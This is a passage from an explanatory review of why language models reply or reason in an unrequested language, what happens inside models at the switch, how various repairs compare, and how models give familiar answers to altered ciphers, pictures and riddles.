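The newest large test covers agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. In *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 agent tasks, including shopping, travel planning and customer service, into 23 languages and ran them on five frontier models. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, read all the text a user would see and marked a run as consistent only if the agent's own prose stayed in the right language throughout. The table shows the percentage of consistent runs, grouped by how well resourced the language is.

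| Model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.5 | 84.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 89.0 | 86.9 | 84.9 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 99% that good chat models reached in 2024, because a run can contain dozens of messages and a single English sentence fails it. Still, every model did worse as the languages became less common, as one would expect if models fall back on a default more easily in languages they handle less well.

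The type of task mattered even more. On VitaBench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, between 94.7% and 99.9% of runs were consistent in language. On DeepPlanning, which asks for structured travel and shopping plans, the range was 57.5% to 90.0%. Poor planning ability does not explain the lower range, since Qwen 3.8 Max completed more of the planning tasks than any other model and still changed language in about a quarter of its runs.

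Kuang and colleagues sampled 2,000 inconsistent runs from DeepPlanning and ClawEval, another of their four task sets, and found that 91.2% of the switches were to English. They then read 20 runs from each set. On ClawEval, agents commonly put a short English remark, such as "Let me check the weather now", before a tool call. On DeepPlanning, 13 of the 20 replies introduced a plan with a short English remark, then continued in the user's language.

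The 91.2% is a share of switches in runs that had already gone wrong, so it describes the direction of the failures, not how common they are. Kuang and colleagues suspect that the remarks come from training data, but have not tested this. Another possible explanation is the English in the tasks themselves. The tools kept their English names in every language, and the travel plans had to use English labels such as "Day 1:" so that the scoring program could read them. The scorers did not count these labels as errors, but a model that has just read English, or is about to write it, may continue in English. Running the same tasks with tool names and labels in Spanish, for example, would help separate the two explanations.

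A default language can also cause trouble where users do not see it, such as in tool calls. In one shopping task, Qwen 3.8 Max had to find products in a Telugu catalogue, but it first searched with English phrases, which returned nothing. It made 158 searches, 126 of which returned nothing, before Telugu queries found the last products it needed. The English version of the task took five searches. The consistency score does not cover tool calls, so it would not have recorded this problem.

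Many languages are much rarer than any in these tests. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked five models for longer pieces of writing, such as an email to a former professor, in 141 languages. They sorted the languages into six classes, from 0 (the fewest resources) to 5 (the most). In class 5, all the models stayed in the requested language almost every time. In the two hardest classes, they did so less often, and the rates varied more.

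| Model | Class 0 (14 languages) | Class 1 (68 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 76.5 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.6 | 86.4 |

Some of these failures may be measurement errors. Mukherjee and colleagues' language detector gave exactly the right label for only 90.0% of text known to be in class 0 languages, so Gemini's 89.3% is about the highest score that could be expected on this test. The gap between Gemini and Llama 4 is too large to attribute to detector errors, since the same detector scored both models.

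The results show that models have trouble replying in low-resource languages, but not that they fall back on English, because the study did not report which languages the models used instead. A reply in English and a reply in a larger related language would count as the same failure.

### The language of reasoning

Reasoning models provide a better test of which language a model falls back on, because many of them have two dominant languages. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. English and Chinese were the most common languages in the models' training data. The researchers gave the models questions in 11 languages, told them which language to think in, and identified the language they used.

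The next table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter version on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It omits small remainders, including text whose language the detector could not identify.

| Told to think in | Language used when the question was in English | Language used when the question was in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| French | English 100% | English 97%, French 3% |
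| German | English 70%, German 30% | German 96%, English 2% |
| Russian | Russian nearly 100% | Russian nearly 100% |
| Japanese | Chinese 89%, Japanese 3%, English 2% | Chinese 80%, Japanese 9%, English under 1% |
| Chinese | Chinese 88%, English 1% | Chinese 91%, English under 1% |

The Japanese row is the most informative. When the model failed to think in Japanese, it nearly always used Chinese. The question was in English, so the model was neither copying the question's language nor simply falling back on English. Qi and colleagues point out that the unrequested languages were overwhelmingly English or Chinese, and take this as a sign that the reasoning examples used in training determine which language the model falls back on.

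That explains why the model fell back mainly on two languages, but not why it used one rather than the other. Similarity may have played a part, since Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, and French shares an alphabet with English. The language of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked questions in German and requested reasoning in Japanese, the model used English 56% of the time and Chinese 41%. Similarity also doesn't explain why the model could keep to Russian but hardly ever to French. The amounts of Russian and French reasoning in its training might, but those amounts are not public.

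The switch became more common as the problems got harder. The same model thought in the requested language 94.0% of the time on school-level word problems and 46.3% of the time on AIME. This comes closer than the other cases to testing the effect of increasing pressure, though the two problem sets differ in more than difficulty.

The model could write in the languages it avoided. When Qi and colleagues began its reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, it continued in that language 97.9% of the time on AIME, but its accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Thinking in English or Chinese therefore helped the model reach correct answers, so any training that rewards correct answers would tend to strengthen the habit.

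Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, had a finer scale of difficulty. They used logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and varied the number of islanders from two to eight. Models generally mixed languages more as the puzzles grew, and did so most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. The researchers measured mixing with entropy:

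H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of lines in language i. Reasoning that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03 with natural logarithms, and reasoning in a single language has an entropy of 0. Reasoning about an Arabic puzzle would therefore score 0 whether it was entirely in English or entirely in Arabic. Rising entropy shows that a model's reasoning is less concentrated in one language, but not that it has moved toward the model's default language.

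English and Chinese appeared often, but one model's reasoning on Arabic puzzles also included Persian, and another's included Spanish. Neither Persian nor Spanish is an obvious majority language in training. Some of the apparent Persian may be Arabic, because the two languages share a script and the language detector can confuse them.

Wang and colleagues also compared three of DeepSeek's imitation models with the ordinary assistants they were built from or closely matched. Average entropy rose from 0.07 in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.23 in its imitation counterpart, and from 0.17 in Qwen2.5 32B to 0.26 in its counterpart. Training on examples of reasoning seems to have increased language mixing, though the proportion of each language in those examples is unknown.

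Final answers mostly stayed in the user's language, even when the reasoning mixed languages. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because training usually rewards the final answer and leaves the steps unconstrained. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics test in 18 languages, likewise found that ordinary models kept to the language of the question while reasoning models often did not, especially in their thinking. A single default language for the whole model cannot account for this, because the pretraining is the same for both parts of a reply, yet the reasoning drifts to English or Chinese and the answer usually does not.

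### When training pushes a model out of English

If English is the default, which language does a model reply in when English becomes unlikely? Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, came across an answer while studying unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information. They invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each person in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean), making 1,400 question-and-answer pairs. They trained models until the models had memorised nearly all the answers, then trained them on some of the English pairs to make the correct answers less probable.

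After this, Qwen2 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave most of its answers in Chinese. The researchers split each answer into short overlapping fragments and calculated the percentage not in the language of the question. This was 100% for English, German and Russian questions, 95.7% for Korean and 0% for Chinese. The model still retained most of the facts it was supposed to keep. A standard test that matched wording scored its answers to English questions about those facts at zero, but 90% were correct when ChatGPT compared their meaning and ignored their language.

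When Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, however, the model tended to answer English questions in Spanish. It still answered Hindi and Thai questions in the right language, and usually did so for German. Llama 2, an older model trained mainly on English, barely switched languages.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that, because the training penalised the English wording of an answer, a model that links languages closely could avoid the penalty by giving the same answer in another language. They measured how similar each language was to English in the first layer of each model, on a scale where 1 means identical. In Qwen2, Chinese was the closest at 0.90, followed by German at 0.87. In Llama 3.1, Spanish was the closest at 0.94, with German at 0.93.

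Two matches are weak support, because if each model had picked one of its four non-English languages at random, both would have picked the closest one with a probability of one in 16. The difference between Spanish and German is also very small. Chinese is probably one of the most common languages in Qwen2's training, so a fallback to the most common language other than English would give the same result. The escape-route explanation also doesn't account for Qwen2 answering German and Russian questions in Chinese, since the unlearning had not penalised answers in German or Russian.

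In a further experiment, the models memorised the facts only in English and then unlearned them in English. Neither Qwen2 nor Llama 2 switched language. Qwen2 could still write Chinese, but it had not learned these answers in Chinese. The switch apparently depended on recent training on the same answers, not just on Chinese being common in pretraining or close to English.

### Commonest, nearest or customary

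The idea that models are pulled toward the most common language of their training fits most of the evidence but is too simple to explain all of it. That language is usually English, and most wrong-language replies are in English. But Llama 3 began to favour English only after post-training, and DeepSeek's model switched to Chinese when it should have been thinking in Japanese. Models whose training text was mostly English also often replied in Korean to the mixed-language questions described earlier.

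The prompt can also override a model's default to English. Command R normally replied to English prompts in English 99.5% of the time. When Marchisio and colleagues put a single example exchange in another language before the prompt, this fell to 5.5%. They did not report which languages it used instead, but it most likely copied the language of the example, a case of context anchoring.

Nearness also fits only some cases. It fits the switch from Japanese to Chinese, and perhaps Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 after unlearning. It does not fit the case where Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, started explaining the uses of oil in Chinese and then continued in German. It also fits poorly with Llama 3, which replied in English to both Korean and Japanese questions.

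Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested whether models confuse similar languages more often than dissimilar ones. They gave six small models four examples in one language, followed by prompts from the Language Confusion Benchmark that called for a reply in another. Failures did not correlate strongly with linguistic similarity or with how close the languages were in the model's internal representations; all the correlations were below 0.3. The amount of text available in a language had no strong effect either, and the pattern of failures differed considerably between models.

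Only the writing system had a consistent effect. Models failed more often when the reply had to be in a non-Latin script, but examples in such scripts caused fewer failures in other languages. These results cover only how often models failed, so the distance between languages could still predict which language a model uses instead. Although the models tested had at most four billion parameters, the results make it unlikely that one simple measure of distance will predict the behaviour of models in general.

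The best explanation is that a model tends to use the language in which it learned to do that kind of task. This accounts for models that reason in English or Chinese and then answer in Arabic, and for agents that write an English remark before a tool call and then return to the user's language. It also fits the Command R experiment, where changing the language of the sample answers changed how well the model kept to the user's language. Nearness may then matter when a model has learned the task in more than one language, as DeepSeek's model did in English and Chinese.

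This explanation has the same weakness as the one for mixed-language prompts. Outsiders who cannot see the training data may infer what it contains from the behaviour they want to explain. The Command R and unlearning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the data themselves, but neither tested the explanation directly. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model to reason or use tools in different languages, such as Spanish and Korean, and check whether each copy switches to its own training language when a user asks for a third.

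## How wrong-language replies arise and how they are reduced

Training data helps explain which language a model falls back on, but not how a foreign word gets into a reply that began in the right language. Researchers can trace how this happens in open models, because anyone can inspect and change their internal workings.

### One Chinese word in a Hebrew sentence

Qwen3-8B, one such open model, put a Chinese word in the middle of a Hebrew translation. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in the conference poster for *Language Confusion Gate*, list the tokens that were most probable at that position. These were the first six:

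| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Chinese word for "even more" | 26.17% |
| Start of a Hebrew word | 20.41% |
| Another Chinese word for "even more" | 11.62% |
| Start of a Hebrew word | 9.62% |
| Start of a Hebrew word | 5.49% |
| Hebrew word for "more" | 4.57% |

In the poster's list of ten tokens, the Hebrew ones add up to about 43% and the Chinese ones to about 38%. But the Hebrew share is spread over seven tokens, so the most probable single token is Chinese.

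Always taking the top token can make stray words more likely than choosing at random according to the probabilities. In this case, it would produce the Chinese word every time, while random choice would produce Chinese only about 38% of the time.

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined positions where Qwen3-8B might switch language. The top choice was a wrong-language token 56.74% of the time, but a right-language token was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Always taking the top token would therefore often give the wrong language. When the researchers tried it, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

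If the model could not continue in the right language, tokens in that language should be far down the list. The figures fit a close competition between candidates better. They are not conclusive, because the first letters of a Hebrew word can fit almost any Hebrew sentence, so their presence near the top doesn't show that the model could have finished the word sensibly.

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) gives stronger evidence against missing ability as the cause of wrong-language replies. In its tests, Llama 3 8B summarised articles. With a plain prompt in Thai, 99.39% of the summaries were in the wrong language. When the prompt also named Thai as the language to use, only 2.30% were. By the odds formula, naming the language multiplied the odds of a Thai summary by about 7,000. For Korean, it multiplied the odds by about 700, but 27% of the summaries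 were still in the wrong language.

A model can also still answer correctly after switching language. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions, and Llama 3.1 8B gave 58.2% of its answers in Hindi script. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, it now answered 148 in Hindi script, and 120 of those answers were still correct.

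### Where the switch happens inside the model

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 8B, which often replies in English to users who write in other languages. They call the first token in an unintended language the confusion point. To test its importance, they replaced only that token with the one a multilingual version of the model produced for the same prompt.

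Replacing one token raised the share of replies entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%. This closed just over half of the gap to the multilingual version, which scored 96.8%. Wrong-language replies may therefore be largely due to context anchoring that starts from a single token. The replacement worked less well in some languages, such as Korean, where the share rose only from 23% to 45%.

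Nie and colleagues then looked at what happens just before the confusion point. Only the model's last layer produces the actual prediction, so they used a tuned lens to study the earlier layers. A tuned lens is a set of small trained modules, one for each layer, that estimate which token the model would predict from that layer's activations. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, they counted how many of the ten most likely tokens at each layer were in English and how many were in the user's language.

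English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, even when the reply was in the right language. Tokens in the user's language overtook them in the last few layers in correct replies, but not in confused ones.

Part of this result is true by definition, since the last layer must favour English if the model is about to write an English word. It is more informative that correct replies also go through a stage dominated by English. In this model, falling back on English looks more like a failure to move away from English in the last layers than a move toward it.

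To find out what drives this failure, Nie and colleagues scored the model's neurons, small units that each add something to a layer's output:

importance = log p(wrong token, with the neuron) − log p(wrong token, without it)

A neuron that raised the probability of an English word from 20% to 25% would score log(0.25/0.20), or about 0.22. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the last layers. The researchers then compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons to set to zero while the model ran. With no neurons set to zero, the model wrote 35.7% of lines in the right language.

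- Choosing the neurons that most often scored highly made almost no difference.
- Choosing those with the highest total scores raised the figure to 67.1%.
- Choosing those whose scores fell most after multilingual training raised it to 77.8%.

This shows that some late neurons help to cause the English output, which the lens readings alone could not show. The edit is less impressive as a repair. The paper describes the edited model as on par with the multilingual version for most languages, but the edited model came within five percentage points of that version in only three of 14 (Chinese, Italian and Portuguese). The best way of choosing neurons also requires a multilingual version of the model, and a developer who has one could use it instead.

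*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev, 2025) also found that language is easiest to identify in the last layers. In the final layer of a small Qwen model, a single direction in the activations distinguished English from each of four other languages with 95% to 99% accuracy. The researchers gave the model English text that changed language halfway and removed this direction from the later layers. For Chinese, this brought the model's predictions 42% closer to those for all-English text. For Hindi it had no effect, even though the direction distinguished Hindi from English with 98% accuracy. Researchers may therefore be able to identify the language from a layer's activations without being able to change it there.

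The early layers matter too. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen 2.5 toward a requested language at every layer, then tested skipping the steering at one layer at a time. Skipping either of the first two layers did the most harm, and skipping upper layers did more harm than skipping middle ones. The failure may become visible in the last layers, while the early ones help to identify which language the prompt calls for.

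When stray words from another language appear in a reply, model activity specific to that language seems to be involved. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, some of which respond mainly to one language. In five models, the activation of the Chinese feature tended to rise just before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting that feature at that point made the switch less common, but subtracting the English feature had little effect.

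### How far the training data explains it

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention*, propose a causal account of language confusion. They treat the mix of languages in the training data as a confounder, a common cause of two other things. In their account, it biases the model's internal representation of language (the language vector) toward English, and it also affects the output directly. What the user wants is the effect of the prompt alone:

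Pr(A | do(P)) = Σ Pr(A | do(V)) · Pr(V | do(P))

Here P is the prompt, V the language vector and A the output. The sum runs over all values of V, and "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. If the account is right, setting V directly should remove the bias that the training data gave it.

To do this, they trained a simple classifier to find the 4% of activation values that were most useful for telling languages apart. They measured how an example in the target language shifted these values, averaged the shift over 50 pairs of prompts, and added that average to the values while the model ran. Llama 2's share of replies in the right language rose from 46% to 98%. Changing a random 4% of values raised it only to 56%, and changing the least useful 4% lowered it to 36%.

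This is strong evidence that the language vector affects the language of the output, but it doesn't test the role of the training data. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine how the mix of languages in that data affects a model's replies. The mix is also fixed once a model is trained, so it can't by itself explain why only some prompts get replies in the right language.

A proper test would train copies of a model on different mixes of data. The Command R experiment described earlier did this for post-training data and found a large effect. For pretraining data, the base version of Llama 3, which kept replying in Korean, is a counterexample to the simple account.

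Zhang and colleagues suggest a more concrete way in which training could favour some languages. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its own final activations, h, with a stored vector for the token, e:

score = |h| · |e| · cos θ

The vertical bars mean length, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. If two tokens match the activations equally well, the one with the longer vector gets the higher score. In the Hebrew example, the leading Chinese token's vector was 53% longer than the leading Hebrew token's. When the researchers divided each score by the length of the token's vector, the Chinese tokens dropped out of the top ten.

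In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the group that includes Hebrew, Thai and most other scripts. Vector length could therefore act as a built-in prior, somewhat like the biases in the image classifiers discussed earlier.

The researchers say this can't be the whole explanation, because models also confuse languages whose vectors are similar in length. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost no Chinese or Japanese tokens were in the group with the longest vectors, but Chinese or Japanese characters still appeared in 0.38% of its answers to programming tasks. The link between vector length and the amount of training text is an inference, because the researchers did not vary the training data.

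### What the repairs change and what they cost

Developers can change the prompt, the model's weights, its activations, or the scores used to pick the next token. The results in the table come from different models and tests, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly.

| Repair | What it changes | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt (Xie and colleagues) | Prompt | Llama 2 replies in the right language: 46% to 81% | Takes up space in the prompt |
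| Warning and example in the prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Prompt | Qwen3-8B translations with stray Chinese or Japanese: 4.5% to 4.2% | Very small effect |
| Multilingual fine-tuning (Xie and colleagues) | Weights | Llama 2 replies in the right language: 46% to 92% | Lower text quality than with an example in the prompt (0.62 against 0.76) |
| Preference tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights | Similar to the gate on Llama 3.1 8B, much weaker on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a knowledge test: 61.4% to 57.3% |
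| SASFT (Deng and colleagues) | Weights | Over 50% fewer switches in 23 of 30 comparisons | Benchmark scores mostly within two points |
| Setting 100 neurons to zero (Nie and colleagues) | Activations | Llama 3 8B lines in the right language: 35.7% to 77.8% | Accuracy on a reasoning test: 46.4% to 44.9% |
| Language-sensitive intervention (Xie and colleagues) | Activations | Llama 2 replies in the right language: 46% to 98% | Nearly 12 points of question-answering accuracy on Llama 3.1, as measured by Sterz and colleagues |
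| ReCoVeR (Sterz and colleagues) | Activations | Gemma 2 pass rate when asked in English for another language: 81.8% to 94.5% | Llama 3.1 lost about 3 points on question answering and almost nothing on a knowledge test |
| Language Confusion Gate (Zhang and colleagues) | Token scores | Qwen3-8B translations with stray Chinese or Japanese: 4.5% to 0.1% | Also removes some legitimate English |
| Token boosting (Ukarapol and colleagues) | Token scores | Llama 3 8B summaries not in Thai: 99.4% to 0% | Works less well for languages in Latin script |

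Examples in the prompt helped Llama 2 a great deal but barely helped Qwen3-8B. The prompts differed, but the models also made different kinds of errors. Llama 2 often wrote whole passages in English, so an example helped indicate which language to use. Qwen3-8B was already writing in the right language when it inserted a stray word, so an example could add little. The idea of a default language competing with an instruction therefore fits Llama 2's errors better than Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-8B's errors may depend more on the particular words competing at that point in the text.

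Fine-tuning can correct many kinds of fault, so its success reveals little about the cause. It can also change more than intended. In preference tuning, the model learns to prefer a clean reply to one that mixes languages. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *TLPO* that this also penalises the valid parts of the rejected reply. They tried reinforcement learning that rewarded replies without stray languages, but the replies kept getting shorter, perhaps because a stray language has fewer places to appear in a short reply.

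Their own method, TLPO, trains the model only at the confusion point. It takes the most probable tokens there and makes the wrong-language ones less likely and the others more likely. In their tests, this reduced confusion more than training on whole replies did, while preserving accuracy on other tasks. Making a few tokens less likely also reduced the probability of other tokens in the same language. This suggests that tokens of one language share a component, which fits the language features that Deng and colleagues found.

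During fine-tuning, SASFT adds a penalty whenever the feature for an unwanted language rises above its usual level in text in other languages. This reduced switches by 19% to 100% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though the rates were already low. In the smallest Qwen3 model, for example, the share of replies that switched to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. Deng and colleagues found that suppressing the unwanted language worked better than strengthening the wanted one, which is further evidence that a specific competing language causes the switch.

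Token boosting adds a constant, α, to the score of every token in the wanted language. This multiplies the odds of that language by e^α and leaves the relative odds among its tokens unchanged. In the Hebrew example, the odds of Hebrew over Chinese were about 1.15 to 1. An α of 2 would raise them to about 8.5 to 1, and the top token would then be Hebrew.

The Language Confusion Gate instead blocks tokens. It is a small network that uses the model's final activations to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable next, and it rules out Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens where they don't belong. It can't tell Spanish from English, since both use the Latin script. It also made Qwen3-8B use Latin letters less often where they were appropriate, as in product names. On a set of texts where 38.4% of the reference translations contained Latin letters, the share of the model's translations containing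 them fell from 46.3% to 25.9%.

Blocking the wrong script would reduce stray words whatever their cause, so the gate's low error rate is weak evidence about why they occur. The gate's training is better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues used the model's own predictions, corrected for vector length, and no human labels. The model's activations must therefore have contained usable information about the right language even when it was about to write the wrong one. Translation quality also stayed the same, so the replacement tokens were good enough.

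The clearest evidence about what causes wrong-language replies comes from comparing two methods that steer a model away from different languages. Xie and colleagues' language-sensitive intervention steers it away from the dominant language, usually English. ReCoVeR computes a vector for each language by averaging the model's activations over the same sentences in each language, then subtracting the average across all languages. When the reply should be in a different language from the prompt, ReCoVeR adds the vector for the requested language and subtracts the one for the prompt's language.

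Sterz and colleagues tested ReCoVeR and the language-sensitive intervention on questions in seven non-English languages, each with an instruction to answer in a different language. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B used the requested language only 33.1% of the time. ReCoVeR raised this to 93.7%, but the language-sensitive intervention left it almost unchanged, at 33.4%. The model tended to answer in the language of the question, and when asked to answer in English, it did so only 11.9% of the time. The language-sensitive intervention failed because it steers the model away from English, which was not causing the problem. A developer therefore needs to find out which language a model is falling back on before choosing a repair.

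## Familiar answers to altered questions and pictures

A default can affect the content of an answer as well as its language when a question looks like a common one but differs in one decisive detail. For example, a model shown a chicken with three legs may count two, and a model given a famous riddle with the trick removed may still give the trick answer. Researchers know the answer to the common version in advance, so they can check whether the model's wrong answers match it.

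### Why common text is easier to produce

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving each letter back 13 places recovers the original, and this procedure is the same for any message.

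In their account, the model's task is to find the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is the prior. Only one message can produce a given coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the prior should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, so it gives several messages some chance of having produced the text, and the prior helps decide between them. Suppose the first factor favours "infidel" over "infield" by 20 to 1, but the prior favours "infield" by 50 to 1. By the odds formula, the model would write "infidel" about 29% of the time. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

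The prediction was tested on three sets of sentences. The high-probability set came from news articles. The medium-probability set replaced some of the words in those sentences with less likely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The low-probability set scrambled the word order of the medium one, so the letters to decode were the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

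This gap in accuracy doesn't show that the wrong answers were always more common text than the correct ones. For example, GPT-4 decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Annabeth is the more common name, but "Prophetic Users" is hardly more common than "Copyright Users".

GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It was much better at decoding text whose letters had been shifted by 13 places than by 2. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. The model also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

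These scores are out of date, and early reasoning models already did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The effect of task frequency was smaller and sometimes appeared only in the amount of reasoning. For instance, o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens when using second letters, the rarer task.

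### Weakening the prior in Llama 3

In the 2025 study where Llama 3 8B wrote "infield" for "infidel", Zhang and colleagues also tried to find the prior inside the model and reduce its influence. Besides the counting and decoding tasks described earlier, they had the model form acronyms from the first letters of words. It again did better when the answer was a common word.

To locate the prior, they compared the model's ranking of possible answers before it was given the coded word with its ranking of the same answers afterwards. They read off the second ranking at each of the model's 32 layers with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. They repeated this for 10,000 words. In most layers, the two rankings were significantly correlated either for all the questions or for none. This suggests that only some layers carry the prior, but a correlation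 can't show that those layers cause the errors.

The next table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, after different attempts to reduce the prior's influence.

| Change | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Prompt says not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Light fine-tuning of the whole model | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Light fine-tuning of the best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

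The added sentence contains no information about how to count or form acronyms, so the gains on those two tasks are good evidence that the model could already do better than it did. The sentence made almost no difference on the cipher task.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers kept every test answer out of the training data, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. But it was trained on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, 50 times each, and may have learned some of the skill from them. The change in the model's counting errors is more informative. After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and accuracy fell as the rows of letters grew longer, as one would expect if only the difficulty of counting mattered.

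More direct interventions failed. Removing a direction in the activations linked to word frequency raised counting accuracy to 19.8% but lowered acronym accuracy to 6.7%. Steering the model to rely more on its context lowered accuracy on both tasks. Probes, which are small classifiers trained here to recover the correct answers from the model's activations, failed on answers they had not seen in training. Retraining could largely remove the prior's influence, but the researchers found no simple way to turn it off.

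### Pictures with a changed number of parts

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models that take pictures as well as text. They edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no errors on a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, with 2.1% for animals and 6.1% for logos. The models gave the correct answer for the usual version 75.7% of the time.

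One task had no usual answer that a model could have learned in training. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. In 43% of cases, the models gave the number that fit the surrounding cells, following the majority in the picture much as a model can follow the dominant pattern of a conversation.

Later tests found the same kind of error in newer models. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the original pictures in a counting task but only 15.1% of the altered ones. But the effect depended on the subject. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better with the altered versions (85.1%) than with the originals (72.6%).

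The most careful of these tests is *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026). It has 554 pairs of pictures, and most of the numbers are small so that counting is easy. People who saw each picture for a few seconds almost always chose the right number. *CounterCount* tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning turned off.

| Test | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Usual answer given to altered pictures |
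|---|---|---|---|
| Five models (Vo and colleagues) | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5, counting (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| 16 models (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| People (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 98.9% | 97.5% | – |

The tests use different pictures, so the higher score in the third row does not measure progress. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the original pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two much smaller open models did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. Models were much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when the picture had extra parts (22% to 36%).

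### Riddles without the trick

Classic puzzles cause similar errors in text. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and found that they often gave the stock solution even though it no longer fitted. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) paired 30 riddles with versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

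Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they looked for a trick where a literal answer was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer when one was enough, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its replies to these riddles.

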